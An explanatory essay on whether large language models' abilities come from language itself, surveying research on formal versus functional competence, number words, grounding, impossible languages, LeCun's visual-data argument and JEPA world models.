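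Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, or that a system which reasons badly must be a bad model of language. They expected that learning to predict the next word would let a model master formal competence "but not necessarily" functional competence. In the 2024 version of the paper, they judged LLMs' formal competence in English to be near human level and their functional competence to be patchy. They observed that scaling had improved functional competence less consistently than formal competence, and that developers had turned to further training and external tools.

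The formal half of the prediction has held up very well. GPT-2 already wrote mostly grammatical sentences in 2019, though they often made little sense. Models also learn grammar early in training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the internal representations of LLMs at successive stages of training to predict the brain activity of people processing language. After about 10 billion tokens, predictions suddenly became better for the left hemisphere than for the right, just as the models acquired formal competence. Functional competence came later. DeepSeek's model was pretrained on more than a thousand times as many tokens. If it learned grammar at a similar point, nearly all of its pretraining went into learning other things.

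The claim about functional competence is harder to judge, partly because "not necessarily" is difficult to refute. Functional competence has improved enormously since 2024, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of further training Mahowald and colleagues described. But that training mostly built on what models had already learned in pretraining, and GPT-4.5, with its larger pretraining run, was still better at mathematics than its predecessor. Text prediction has therefore produced more functional competence than a reader of the 2023 paper would probably have expected, though not enough by itself.

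Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that post-training had markedly improved reasoning, but that formal competence was still much easier for a model to learn. In the early 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good benchmark scores do not establish robust competence in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning is likely to improve social reasoning less than other kinds of reasoning, since software can't easily check whether a model has understood why a friend is upset.

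Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that LLMs might need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, as people have. Hanna and colleagues looked for this separation in five LLMs, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task on its own. For example, a model given "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". To test a circuit, they replaced the activity outside it with activity from a similar input that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still predicted "are", the circuit was sufficient for the task.

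In the language models tested, circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with circuits for functional tasks, which resembles the human arrangement. But the formal circuits did not overlap much with one another either, whereas in people a single network handles all formal tasks. A second test gave more support for a separation, because circuits from each kind of task did better on other tasks of that kind than on tasks of the other kind. These models seem to have something looser than a single language network. If stronger models are organised in the same way, they did not need a humanlike division to get better at reasoning.

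Lupyan and colleagues reject the distinction itself. They accept that an LLM probably uses different mechanisms to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient, but argue that this doesn't show that its ability to diagnose is independent of language, since the model learned medicine from text. They also note that many LLMs solve problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, which they compare to inner speech. People seem to differ from LLMs here, since a person can solve an equation while the language network is barely active, whereas LLMs do best on long problems when they write out their reasoning.

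## The claim that intelligence is embedded in language

Lupyan and colleagues doubt that brain scans can show what language contributes to thought. They argue that a language contains much of the intellectual work of the people who developed it, so anyone who learns the language acquires the results of that work. If that is right, LLMs' abilities depend as much on the text they are trained on as on how they learn, and the same network trained on something else would not have become as capable.

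### Words as ready-made abstractions

Words such as "debt", "cousin" and "seven" pick out things that a learner would not easily notice alone. Generations of speakers found these distinctions useful and passed them on, and a child now picks up thousands of them by learning to talk. Lupyan and colleagues describe a vocabulary as a compression scheme that lets people convey a situation in a few symbols, keeping what matters to them and dropping the rest. To predict text well, a learner has to work out how the symbols relate to each other, for instance that people repay debts. So any sufficiently powerful learner trained on language, whether a child or a machine, ends up with a compressed model of the world as people see it.

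Some of this can be tested in people. Given the same examples, people learn a category more easily if it has a name or if its parts are easy to name. Number words are a better test of whether people need the words, because some people have grown up without them.

### Life without number words

Without counting, people can see exactly how many things there are up to about three, and they can estimate larger amounts with errors that grow in proportion to the amount. Someone whose estimates of 4 objects are typically off by 0.6 will typically be off by about 1.5 for 10 objects. A counting system lets people be exact about larger numbers too. Each number word means one more than the word before, so a herder can remember overnight that there were 17 goats and notice in the morning that there are 16.

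The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no such list. In 2004, Peter Gordon showed Pirahã adults small groups of objects and asked them to lay out the same number of batteries. They did well up to two or three but were only roughly right above that.

Michael Frank and colleagues returned in 2008 and first tested the words. When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, speakers used the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took some away, some speakers used the same word for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "a small amount". The researchers then asked people to match a row of spools with a row of balloons. People were nearly always exactly right when they could see the spools, even with larger numbers. They made errors when they had to remember the quantity, for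 example after watching objects drop one by one into a can.

Gordon had found errors even when the objects stayed in view, and Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found the same in a 2012 study. They pointed out that people in the village Frank had visited had received some teaching about numbers. The studies found that the Pirahã have difficulty remembering exact large quantities, but their results differ on whether the Pirahã can match them by sight.

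Pirahã life also gives people little reason to count, so their culture could explain the results just as well as their language. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by studying four deaf adults in Nicaragua who used money and lived among people who count. They were homesigners, people who have had no access to a sign language and communicate with gestures they invented themselves. The researchers asked them to retell short stories in which a number mattered, and to lay out as many objects as they were shown. For numbers above three, the homesigners often held up the wrong number of fingers, though usually a close one, and did not reliably lay out the right number of objects. Hearing Nicaraguans with no schooling did better on the same kind of task.

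So living in a culture that counts is not enough to learn exact large numbers. However, the study included only four people, and they lacked any conventional language, not just number words, so it can't isolate the effect of number words. The contribution of number words also seems limited. Frank and colleagues called them a "cognitive technology", a tool for storing and handling exact quantities. This is compatible with what two of them, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson, later argued, that language is mainly for communication.

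Number may also be an unusually favourable example. In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) accepts that people need symbols to grasp exact numbers above three. But he points out that infants and animals already reason about objects, agents and causes, so many of our words probably label distinctions that people would have made anyway. Nobody knows how many words are like "seven", which people need in order to grasp the concept, and how many are like "dog", which label a distinction they would make without the word.

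### Three versions of the claim

Other writers also say that the intelligence of LLMs comes from the text, but they mean different things by it.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, makes the simplest version of the claim in The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?*. A grammar book is nearly enough to write one correct sentence, but a coherent page also takes logic and clear thinking. A scientific paper, for example, sets out a hypothesis and then the evidence for it. Kelly concludes that the order of the words preserves the reasoning that produced them, and that LLMs extract it. If so, models should reason better when they learn from text that spells out more of the reasoning, as small models do when they learn from the chains of thought of stronger ones. But Kelly goes too far in claiming that an essay contains some of "the actual thinking itself". Most published writing leaves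 out the dead ends, and R1-Zero learned much of its backtracking from its own attempts rather than from such writing.

The second version concerns what people know about the world, whether or not they reason about it on the page. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, propose that language is a collective world model. Each person learns from their own senses and actions, and people then adjust their words until they can understand one another. The researchers treat any sentence m as a random sample from a probability distribution:

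m ~ q(m | x, a)

Here x stands for everything the members of a society have perceived, and a for everything they have done. An LLM has no access to x or a. It is trained only on a very large number of sentences, and learns how probable each one is. To do that well, it has to build an internal representation whose structure mirrors the one the sentences came from.

This version can be tested. If an LLM learns the world as people represent it, it should pick up features of human perception as well as of the world. The wavelengths of visible light lie along a line, with red and violet at opposite ends, but people perceive colours as a circle in which violet is close to red. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, and the ratings formed this circle. That fits the theory, although the models could also have learned the circle from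 the many web pages that describe the colour wheel. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is still limited.

Bright Simons, a Ghanaian entrepreneur and writer, makes the strongest claim in *The Social Edge of Intelligence*, an essay published in The Ideas Letter in April 2026. He imagines training the same transformer on everything written in Egypt and Mesopotamia around 3000 BC, then on the texts of Athens in 300 BC, and so on through Rome, Baghdad and Florence to the present. The first model could draft letters for officials but would lack the concept of the syllogism, and each later model would be smarter than the one before. Simons concludes that a model's intelligence depends on the social complexity of the civilisation that wrote its training text, and not on its architecture, size or training compute.

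The thought experiment can't support the second half of that conclusion, because it keeps the architecture fixed and so could not reveal any effect of changing it. It also changes several other things at once. Modern civilisation is more complex than Old Kingdom Egypt, but it has also produced vastly more text and far more scientific knowledge, and either might be what makes the last model smarter. Training models only on old text could help separate some of these causes, and a few such models now exist.

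Simons also fears that AI will undermine its own foundations, as people argue less with one another and machines produce more of their writing. He cites an experiment in which about 300 people wrote short stories. Judges rated the stories written with help from GPT-4 as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. This is evidence that AI makes writing more uniform, but not that later models will be less capable, particularly now that they also learn from rewards for correct answers, which do not depend on how varied human writing is.

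### Is it language or prediction?

Rothschild treats the last decade of AI as a huge experiment in cognitive science. Developers have trained neural networks on images, games, driving, speech and text. In his view, only those trained extensively on language can reason across many subjects, combining, say, physics with what people want. He thinks this is because language makes such reasoning computationally manageable. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million, most of which describe things like the pavement and the thief's jacket. A system that predicts video has to deal with all of that detail, but in text someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

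He recognises that compactness can't be the whole explanation. Chess notation is even more compact than language, but it can only describe chess, whereas language can describe almost anything.

Rothschild wrote the paper in 2024 and thinks later developments have not changed the basic argument. He also gives examples of what would refute it. One is a video system, trained without any language, whose continuations of a scene show a strong grasp of causes, people's aims and numbers. Another is a game-playing system that learns a new game as quickly as a person. The main weakness of his evidence is that it does not come from a designed experiment. Companies have spent much more on general-purpose text models than on general-purpose models of anything else, and most tests of general reasoning are written in words.

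Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving* (2025), attribute intelligence mainly to prediction. They draw on an older idea in neuroscience, that brains evolved to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. Someone reaching for a cup of water, for example, constantly predicts where their hand will be and corrects the errors. On this view, text was just the first data on which engineers tried prediction at a huge scale, and a strong enough predictor trained on other rich data should also become intelligent. They point out that similar networks can model sound and video and control robots.

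The progress in robotics is weaker evidence than it seems, because Agüera y Arcas and Manyika credit it to vision-language-action models, which learn partly from language. They also write that training on the collective output of many people gives an LLM more breadth than any single person, which is close to what Lupyan's group believes. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, from a 2025 symposium, Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues list the power of prediction as the first lesson of LLMs and the choice of language as the second. Both sides therefore agree that prediction matters, but they disagree about whether it would have worked as well on other data.

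### Training without language

Lupyan and colleagues describe the experiment that would decide whether intelligence is embedded in language. Researchers would train equally strong networks on data without language and compare them with LLMs on nonverbal versions of the same tasks. Lupyan and colleagues predict that the networks without language would often beat LLMs at what other animals can do but struggle with distinctively human abilities, such as analogy and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

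Nobody has done this at the scale of a frontier model, and it would be hard to do cleanly because videos on the web are full of speech, captions and signs. If the network failed, its supporters could also blame the training method. The nearest evidence comes from models built for other purposes.

**Genomes.** Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about 9 trillion letters. In 2025, Nathan Breslow and colleagues gave it puzzles written in the four letters of DNA, each requiring it to infer a rule from a few examples, and gave LLMs equivalent puzzles. Evo 2 improved steadily as it saw more examples, much as the LLMs did. This ability to learn from examples in the input seems to come from predicting any sufficiently rich data, though many researchers had attributed it to special properties of human language.

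Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting missing parts of a video in an abstract representation instead of pixel by pixel. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested it on pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one standard test, its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip 98% of the time, while the multimodal LLMs they tested were close to chance. Lupyan's group would expect this, since many animals know without language that objects don't vanish. Google's video generator Veo 3 can do more, including solving simple mazes, but it learned from videos with written descriptions, so it doesn't count as a model without language.

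Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) found that adding code to a model's training text improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8% compared with text alone. But people write code and fill it with English names and comments.

Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters on strings of symbols with nested structure, like correctly matched brackets, before training it on English. It needed about a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained only on English. Training on meaningless symbols can therefore help a network learn language, though the network can't learn any facts from them.

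The result that fits least well with the view of Lupyan's group concerns analogy. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million parameters, and no language, on puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. It solved about 45% of the test puzzles in the first version of Chollet's ARC benchmark, more than many LLMs of the time. The network therefore did a kind of relational reasoning without words. However, it can only solve grid puzzles, and people designed the puzzles it trained on.

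These results count against the idea that language is the only source of abstract abilities. A good predictor trained on DNA can learn to infer rules, and one trained on video can learn some basic physics. But none of these models has the breadth of even an early LLM, and the argument about language is meant to explain that breadth. Rothschild's generalisation still holds on this evidence, though a serious attempt to train a video model of the same size might overturn it.

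### Why a library is not intelligent

The claim by Lupyan and colleagues that intelligence is embedded in language depends heavily on their condition that the learner be "sufficiently powerful." Without that condition, the claim would be open to the objection that a national library holds much of the text LLMs train on, yet no one thinks the library can reason.

A dog that lives with a family hears much the same speech as the family's toddler, but only the toddler learns to talk. Children can also know words before they understand them. They can usually recite the numbers up to ten long before they grasp that the last number they reach when counting things is how many there are. The smaller GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers, though they had trained on the same text as the largest model, which could. The text therefore contained what a network needed to learn addition, but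 only a large enough network could use it.

A more accurate claim, therefore, is that text contains the results of intelligence in a form that some learners can recover. This also limits Simons's claim, because a model's abilities depend on the learner as well as on the civilisation. It does not settle how much must be built into the learner before it starts learning, a question linguists were disputing long before LLMs.

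### Does grammar have to be innate?

Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children hear too little speech, and too few corrections, to work out the grammar of their language from scratch. He concludes that they are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on what a human language can be. LLMs learn to write grammatical English without such constraints built in. Steven Piantadosi, who has co-written work with Fedorenko and Gibson, argued in a 2023 paper that this refutes Chomsky's approach. The models learn grammar and meaning together through a general learning method, which many linguists had thought impossible.

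Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull had already answered in the New York Times that March, arguing that a learner able to learn anything explains nothing about human language. In their view, people can learn only certain kinds of language, whereas ChatGPT and similar programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". For example, a language that formed the negative by inserting a word after every third word would count as impossible, because no known language has rules that count words this way.

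The only experiment they cited, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers in 2020, used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind ChatGPT. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran the test on transformers. They altered a collection of English text and trained five small GPT-2 models on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence at random. Others shuffled them by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length, or reversed part of the sentence. In another, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb.

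The models learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. The models were also better at detecting a misplaced marker when it belonged right after the verb than when it belonged four words later.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that any learner would find the shuffled languages hard, because a randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn and a different shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They put more weight on the altered languages that the models learned almost as easily as English, including the partly reversed one, because a good model of human learning should have failed to learn those. Tim Hunter (2025) criticizes the verb-marker comparison. A rule that puts the marker directly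 after the verb doesn't depend on phrase structure either, so the comparison doesn't test the kind of rule that linguists consider distinctively human.

The reply about complexity is only partly right. Reversing a sentence, or shuffling it by a fixed rule, loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. A perfect predictor would therefore do as well on those versions as on English. If a real network does worse, the gap reflects how easily the network learns each version. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) offers a hint that the network's design matters. Its GPT-2 models had a loss up to 2.25 times as high on fully reversed English as on normal English, while the loss of its recurrent networks hardly differed. Wang and Ma trained each network only once per language, and other researchers have found that LLMs learn reversed text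 well, so the result needs repeating.

Chomsky's claim that language models learn every language equally easily is therefore false for GPT-2, although the languages it learns most easily match human preferences only loosely. The small amount of language a child needs is a harder problem for Piantadosi's side. Bowers and Mitchell note that language models train on many orders of magnitude more language than infants hear. The gap is smaller for some research models, such as those Kallini and colleagues trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. Models trained on this collection learn a good deal of grammar, but most children speak in grammatical sentences by the age of four, after hearing much less. LLMs have shown that a learner can get grammar from text without a universal grammar, but not that children learn it the same way.

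## What text leaves out: perception, bodies and physical action

A child needs far less language than an LLM does, but by the age of four she has also spent years looking at things, picking them up and dropping them. Yann LeCun thinks this experience is what LLMs lack, and he has estimated how much of it a child gets.

### LeCun's calculation

LeCun repeated the calculation in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026. He put the training text of a typical LLM at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At 3 bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 trillion bytes, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. About 115 terabytes have therefore reached the child's brain through the eyes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that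 nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

His earlier versions were much more lopsided. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* reports one from 2023, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* has another from 2024.

| Version | Rate of the optic nerves | Visual data | Text | Visual data divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MB per second | 630 TB by age two | 20 TB | about 30 |
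| 2024 | 20 MB per second | 1,000 TB by age four | 20 TB | about 50 |
| 2026 | 2 MB per second | 115 TB by age four | 60 to 90 TB | 1.3 to 1.9 |

In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun explained to Gamble that he now assumes each nerve fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten, with about a million fibres per eye. The lower rate is more realistic, since Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) a second. LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same even though the child's lead in data has shrunk from fiftyfold to less than twofold, so the conclusion can't depend much on the totals.

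Raw byte counts are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of television static takes up as many bytes as an hour of a documentary, and a baby in a cot sees the same ceiling for a long time. Comparing compressed sizes is slightly fairer. At the quality of Rothschild's poor video call, 16,000 hours take up about 6 terabytes. A model with a loss of 1.8 can compress text to about 2.6 bits per token, so 20 to 30 trillion tokens take up between 6 and 10 terabytes. Both figures are rough, and the video call throws away detail that a child might use, but the child's lead disappears under this equally reasonable way of counting.

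In Business Today, LeCun says there is more to learn from video "because it is more redundant". He has a point, because a system that learns by prediction can learn only from partly predictable data. But then his argument should be about what video shows, such as how objects fall and what happens when they collide, rather than how many bytes it fills.

In February 2026 LeCun added that the text total equals about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). He meant that text is tiny, but the comparison also implies that many thousands of childhoods' worth of video is available to anyone who can process it. LeCun's former team at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen (Assran, Bardes and colleagues' *V-JEPA 2*, 2025). The network learned useful things but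 is still far less capable than a four-year-old, so the volume of visual data can't be sufficient either.

Unlike a model trained only on text, a child acts on what she sees. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in which one kitten of each pair walked around a carousel and pulled the other along in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to judge depth and to put out its paws when approaching a surface, but the passive one learned this only after it could move about freely.

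Blind children are a more direct test of LeCun's figures. A child born blind gets none of the 115 terabytes that the eyes would supply by age four. At one byte per second per fibre, the roughly 300,000 nerve fibres that serve hearing and touch would supply about 17 terabytes in that time, a seventh as much. Some blind children crawl and walk late, but blindness alone does not stop them from becoming as intelligent as anyone else. They still handle objects, move around and talk with people who respond to them, so their intelligence does not show that text would be enough.

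### Can words alone have meaning?

An older argument against learning from text concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, and it applies however much text there is. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get this connection from other symbols. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. Harnad's solution was that a learner must recognise some things through the senses and can then learn about others by description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes, and will then recognise the first zebra she sees.

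In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that language models can't learn meaning from text alone. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it's good at spotting patterns, and after a while it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It handles small talk well. Then the other castaway writes that an angry bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks, and asks for advice. Bender and Koller say the octopus won't be able to help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. On that definition, a system that gets only the expressions has nothing from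 which to learn the relation.

Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, which gave grammatical but useless replies. Today's LLMs give sensible advice about bears. This refutes the octopus story as a prediction about behaviour, but not as a claim about what meaning is. The prediction failed partly because LLMs are trained on far more text than two castaways' chat, including many accounts of what people did about bears. Bender and Koller also allowed that a system could learn some meaning if it was given something besides text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may supply a little of that for code, since a program either runs or fails regardless of what anyone has written about it.

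Harnad himself still thinks LLMs lack grounding completely. In *Language writ large*, he suggests that their coherence may come from constraints that appear in human language at large scale. This is close to saying that the dictionary, if large enough, reveals much of the structure of the world without connecting any word to it.

In his 2023 paper *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything, is possible. The idea goes back to the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in empty space, with no sensations, who would still know that he existed. Such a being might also do mathematics and logic. If pure thinkers are possible, the lack of senses does not by itself show that LLMs cannot think or understand. It is still an open question whether any LLM is such a thinker, and thoughts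 about numbers and oneself seem easier to have without senses than thoughts about physical objects.

Other philosophers think a word can refer to a thing its user could never recognise. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that an LLM's words may refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. This argument works for reference, but reference is a low standard, since Putnam's "elm" referred to elms without giving him any knowledge of them.

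In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick observes that informed people can disagree about how much grounding matters even for human meaning. She therefore turns to the testable question of whether models without grounding represent concepts differently from learners with it.

### What people and models know about things they have never seen

People born blind know a surprising amount about appearance. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked students who had been blind from early life to judge how similar colours were, and their answers came close to the colour wheel that sighted people produce. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to order or sort animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed well about shape and least about colour. Remembered descriptions would not easily explain this result, because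 an animal's colour is much easier to describe than its shape. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how animals look from what kind of animal they are.

A second study by Kim and Bedny's group, from 2021, supports the same conclusion. Blind people agreed less than sighted people about the usual colours of familiar objects, but they knew just as well that two bananas will probably be the same colour and two cars may not be. They gave similar reasons to sighted people, and they made the same distinction for invented objects on an imaginary island. So blind people may not know a particular fact, such as the colour of an animal, but still understand how colour works.

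Text contains some of this knowledge too. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan (2019) measured how similarly the names of the animals in Kim's first study are used in ordinary text. These similarities partly predicted how both blind and sighted people had grouped the animals. LLMs learn from far more text with a far better method, and also recover the colour wheel.

The most thorough comparison is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), which uses human and LLM ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant each word was, how easily it could be pictured, and how much people experienced the thing through touch or with their feet. The models' ratings were most similar to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, less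 similar on sensory features, and least similar on features of movement.

The study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives correlations for two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 learned only from text, while GPT-4 also learned from images.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
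| How easily people can picture it | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77 between improvement and closeness to vision across the 18 features. The correlation was weaker for the other senses tested, so images probably helped. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and the visual features had the most room to improve. On several sensory features, and on experience through the hands, one run of GPT-4 agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed with each other.

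Missing knowledge may explain only part of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its ratings of other words. This suggests the model already had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how people use the scale. The test is also slightly unfair to LLMs because raters have to say how much they experience something with their feet, and a model can only estimate what a person would say.

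Newer models have similar difficulties when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 LLMs abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each word. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better.

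But when the researchers asked the same models to rate words on 14 named features, such as colour, emotion and self-motion, the best model reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people, and here larger models did better. LLMs therefore seem to know roughly how abstract words relate to experience, but they do not draw on this knowledge the way people do. Developers also train these models to answer like a helpful reference work, which may account for some of the dry associations. None of these studies measures how well a model understands physical events, such as whether it can predict that a glass near the edge of a table will fall if someone pulls the cloth.

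### Helen Keller

The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that people in debates about AI still cite Helen Keller, more than 50 years after her death, as evidence that language is the best path to intelligence. An illness left Keller deaf and blind at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller understood that the movements were a name for the water, and she learned words very quickly from then on. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books.

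Keller's life shows that a person can become highly intelligent without most of the data in LeCun's calculation. It also shows how much language can teach about things the learner has never perceived, since she wrote at length about sights and sounds. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was also blind, complained in 1933 that such writing borrowed words for things the writer had never experienced, and critics now make the same complaint about LLMs.

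But Keller learned from more than text. She had seen and heard for her first year and a half, and still had a word for water from that time. She could touch, smell, taste and move, and she already used dozens of gestures with her family. The lesson at the pump worked because she felt the water while Sullivan spelled its name, which is the kind of connection Harnad thinks a learner needs. Her case supports the view that a little grounding can support a lot of learning, but it can't show whether a learner could do without any. In *The World I Live In*, Keller recalled that before Sullivan came she had lived in a "no-world" and did not know that she existed. If that is accurate, language changed how she thought as well as what she knew. But she wrote this account as an adult, after two decades of using language.

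### Predicting without pixels

LeCun wants machines to learn about the world much as a baby does, mainly by watching. He says it doesn't work well to train a network on video the way developers train LLMs on text, by predicting what comes next. As he explains in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody knows how to give a useful probability to every possible video frame. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable. Someone watching a football match can predict roughly where the ball will land but not the position of each blade of grass.

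His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a simplified description of the scene and leaves out what it can't predict. He compares it to the gas law in physics, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores the position of every molecule. In V-JEPA 2, the version for video, it works like this:

1. Encode. One network, the encoder, turns each small patch of a video clip into a list of numbers.
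2. Predict. The training software hides parts of the clip. A second network, the predictor, receives the numbers for the visible parts and estimates the numbers for the hidden ones.
3. Compare. The software encodes the complete clip and measures how far the estimate was from the real numbers. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.
4. Plan. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a new, separate predictor on video of a robot arm. It takes an action as input along with the encoded scene, and estimates how the scene will look, in numbers, after that action. The software can then search for actions that lead to a goal.

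In the third step, the network could predict perfectly without learning anything if the encoder gave the same numbers for every clip. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues compute the target numbers with a second copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, and training never adjusts them directly.

For planning, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the arm holding a cup, and the encoder turns it into numbers z*. For any sequence of actions a₁ to a_T, the software calculates

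distance = |P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z*|

P is the new predictor, s is the arm's position and z is the encoded camera view. The software tries many random action sequences, keeps those with the smallest distance, tries new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The arm then performs only the first action, the camera takes another picture, and the software plans again. By contrast, an LLM controlling a robot usually produces actions directly from the picture and an instruction.

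Assran and colleagues needed less than 62 hours of robot video for the last stage, with no labels showing which attempts had succeeded. They tested the system with a single camera on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in that video. The arm always got within 4 centimetres of a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with the box in 65%.

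This is impressive for a system that had never worked in those rooms or been trained on those tasks, and it outperformed two rival systems. But each laboratory ran only about 10 trials per task, and the arm handled simple objects on a table. People also divided the pick-and-place task into steps for the system by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. LeCun hopes that future versions will divide tasks into steps themselves, with higher layers that predict further ahead in less detail.

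### AMI Labs and other world models

LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop this approach. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, before it had a product or a research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months (Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). Just before the launch, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him published VL-JEPA, a model for images and language with 1.6 billion parameters. It performed about as well as the best conventional models with 2 billion parameters but needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT considers the performance unremarkable, though the saving is useful.

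Since then, researchers at the company have contributed to theory, including Balestriero and LeCun's theorem on when text and picture networks converge. The company has a partner in health care, Nabla, and plans to apply its work in factories, robots and wearable devices. In June 2026, LeCun said of these applications, "It's not going to happen next year" (Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026)). As might be expected of such a young company, AMI Labs does not yet seem to have shown a machine that does something LLM-based systems can't. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's time at Meta, is still the best public evidence for his method.

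Other companies build world models that do generate pixels. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user or an AI agent can explore for a few minutes, though it allows only simple actions such as walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such models produce "what a viewer would see, not what is", according to Transformer. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls current general-purpose systems "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

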